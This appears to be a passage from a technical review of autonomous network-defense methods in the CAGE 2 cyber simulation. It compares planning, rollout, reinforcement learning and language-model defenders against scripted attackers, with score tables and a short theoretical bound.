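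With 15 seconds of search per action, C-POMCP scored −12.98 against B-line and −15.87 against Meander over 100 steps. The competition winner, which had trained for 2,000 minutes, scored −13.69 and −17.16 in the same tests. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. With only 0.05 seconds of search per action, C-POMCP's score against B-line dropped to −25.05.

The planner needed no training phase, but neither attacker was new to it. Its simulator contained both scripts, so it could predict how each would respond to a possible defense. If the real attacker's strategy is not among the planner's guesses, the particle filter can settle on a wrong guess, just as a selector can.

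Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout*, tested what happens when conditions change. Their method first groups similar beliefs about the network and calculates a simple base policy for the groups, which takes 8.5 minutes for CAGE 2. During an incident, it improves on this policy by rollout. For each available action, it estimates the immediate penalty plus the future penalty if the base policy took over afterwards, then chooses the action with the lowest total. It can also search two actions ahead, or simulate the base policy for longer before estimating the remaining penalty.

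The team ran CAGE 2 against B-line normally and then with decoys that stopped working after step 20, as they might if the attacker learned to recognize them. The table gives average scores over 100 steps.

| Defender | Time per action | Decoys always work | Decoys fail after step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition winner, with particle filter | 0.01 s | −13.31 | −56.45 |
| Base policy alone | 0.01 s | −15.19 | −61.72 |
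| Rollout, shortest planning | 0.01 s | −13.32 | −58.23 |
| Rollout, longest planning | 14.80 s | −13.23 | −37.89 |
| C-POMCP | 30 s | −13.32 | −38.71 |

Longer planning gained 0.1 points in the ordinary game and 20.3 points when the decoys failed. The base policy already handles the conditions it was built for, so longer planning adds little until those conditions change. The winner lost 43.1 points when the decoys failed. Rollout scored 18.6 points higher than the winner under the same conditions, so at least that much of the loss was avoidable, though the rest may be due to the game being harder.

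Rollout had the important advantage of an updated simulator in this test. It adapted in about 15 seconds, excluding the time needed to discover that the decoys had failed and to correct the model. The team reports that reinforcement learning methods took minutes or hours to adapt. That comparison is also less impressive than it looks, because their PPO baseline scored −280 even in the ordinary game, about nine times the loss of the PPO defender that the CAGE organizers published.

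The same study also ran the method on a testbed of eight real service copies, where it had to decide which copies to restore. Building the model took considerable work, because the team had to record 24,386 steps of 30 seconds, or about eight and a half days of data, to learn how many alerts each attack produces. They later started background programs that changed the pattern of alerts but left the attacker's strategy the same. Rollout adapted in 19 seconds, and its average cost rose from 20.12 to 20.92, while PPO's rose from 19.71 to 49.71.

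Rollout comes with a guarantee. If the estimate of future cost is exact, the new policy is never worse than the base policy. When the estimate is wrong, the study gives this bound:

loss compared with the best policy ≤ [2γ^ℓ / (1 − γ)] × error in the estimate

Here γ is again the discount factor, and ℓ is the number of actions the method plans ahead. With γ = 0.99 and ℓ = 2, the multiplier is 196, so the bound guarantees little unless the estimate is very accurate. The bound also assumes the model describes the real network. Hammar and colleagues list a poor model among the main limitations, along with the assumption that the attacker does not adapt to the defense.

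### Learning the model from conjectures

The simulator needs correcting when the attacker changes. One approach is conjectural online learning, which Farooq and Zhu (2026) discuss in *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks*. The defender starts with a conjecture, which is a model of its opponent that may be wrong. It compares the model's predictions with what it observes, revises the model and uses the new version to plan its next actions.

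The idling Meander from the discussion of selectors shows why this can help. Its four user alerts and six quiet steps misled a defender that knew only the two ordinary scripts. Suppose the defender allows for Meander idling during an unknown share x of its steps. Under the same invented probabilities, a step is quiet with probability 0.1 + 0.9x and brings a user alert with probability 0.8(1 − x). The value that best fits the ten steps is x = 0.56, close to the true value of 0.5. The ten steps are about 22 times as likely under a Meander that idles this often as under B-line.

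The defender could then plan against a slow Meander it had never met. But this works only because the designer made pace adjustable. If the attacker took a new route at normal speed, the defender would mistake the change for a different amount of idling. A more flexible conjecture covers more attackers but needs more evidence, and the attacker keeps moving while the defender collects it.

### Defenders built on language models

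A general-purpose language model can also respond to attackers without training on them specifically. It can take a description of the network and its alerts as input and apply what it learned about intrusions in its general training. New evidence goes into its context. Like a recurrent policy, it can therefore change its response without changing its weights.

So far, the published comparison favors trained defenders and planners over language-model defenders. In their review of methods for CAGE 2, Hammar and colleagues list three papers on language-model defenders, place all three below the best scores, and classify these defenders as unable to adapt quickly. The review classifies earlier work from 2025 and includes no new test against unfamiliar attackers, and much stronger language models have appeared since.

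A lower score on the standard scripts would also be inconclusive, because the trained defenders practiced on those scripts, B-line and Meander, and would be tested under their best conditions. A more useful test would set both kinds of defender against an attacker that neither had seen, such as one of the trained attackers that defeated KEEP. The attacker would need to be new because the CAGE scripts are public, and a language model may have read their code during training.
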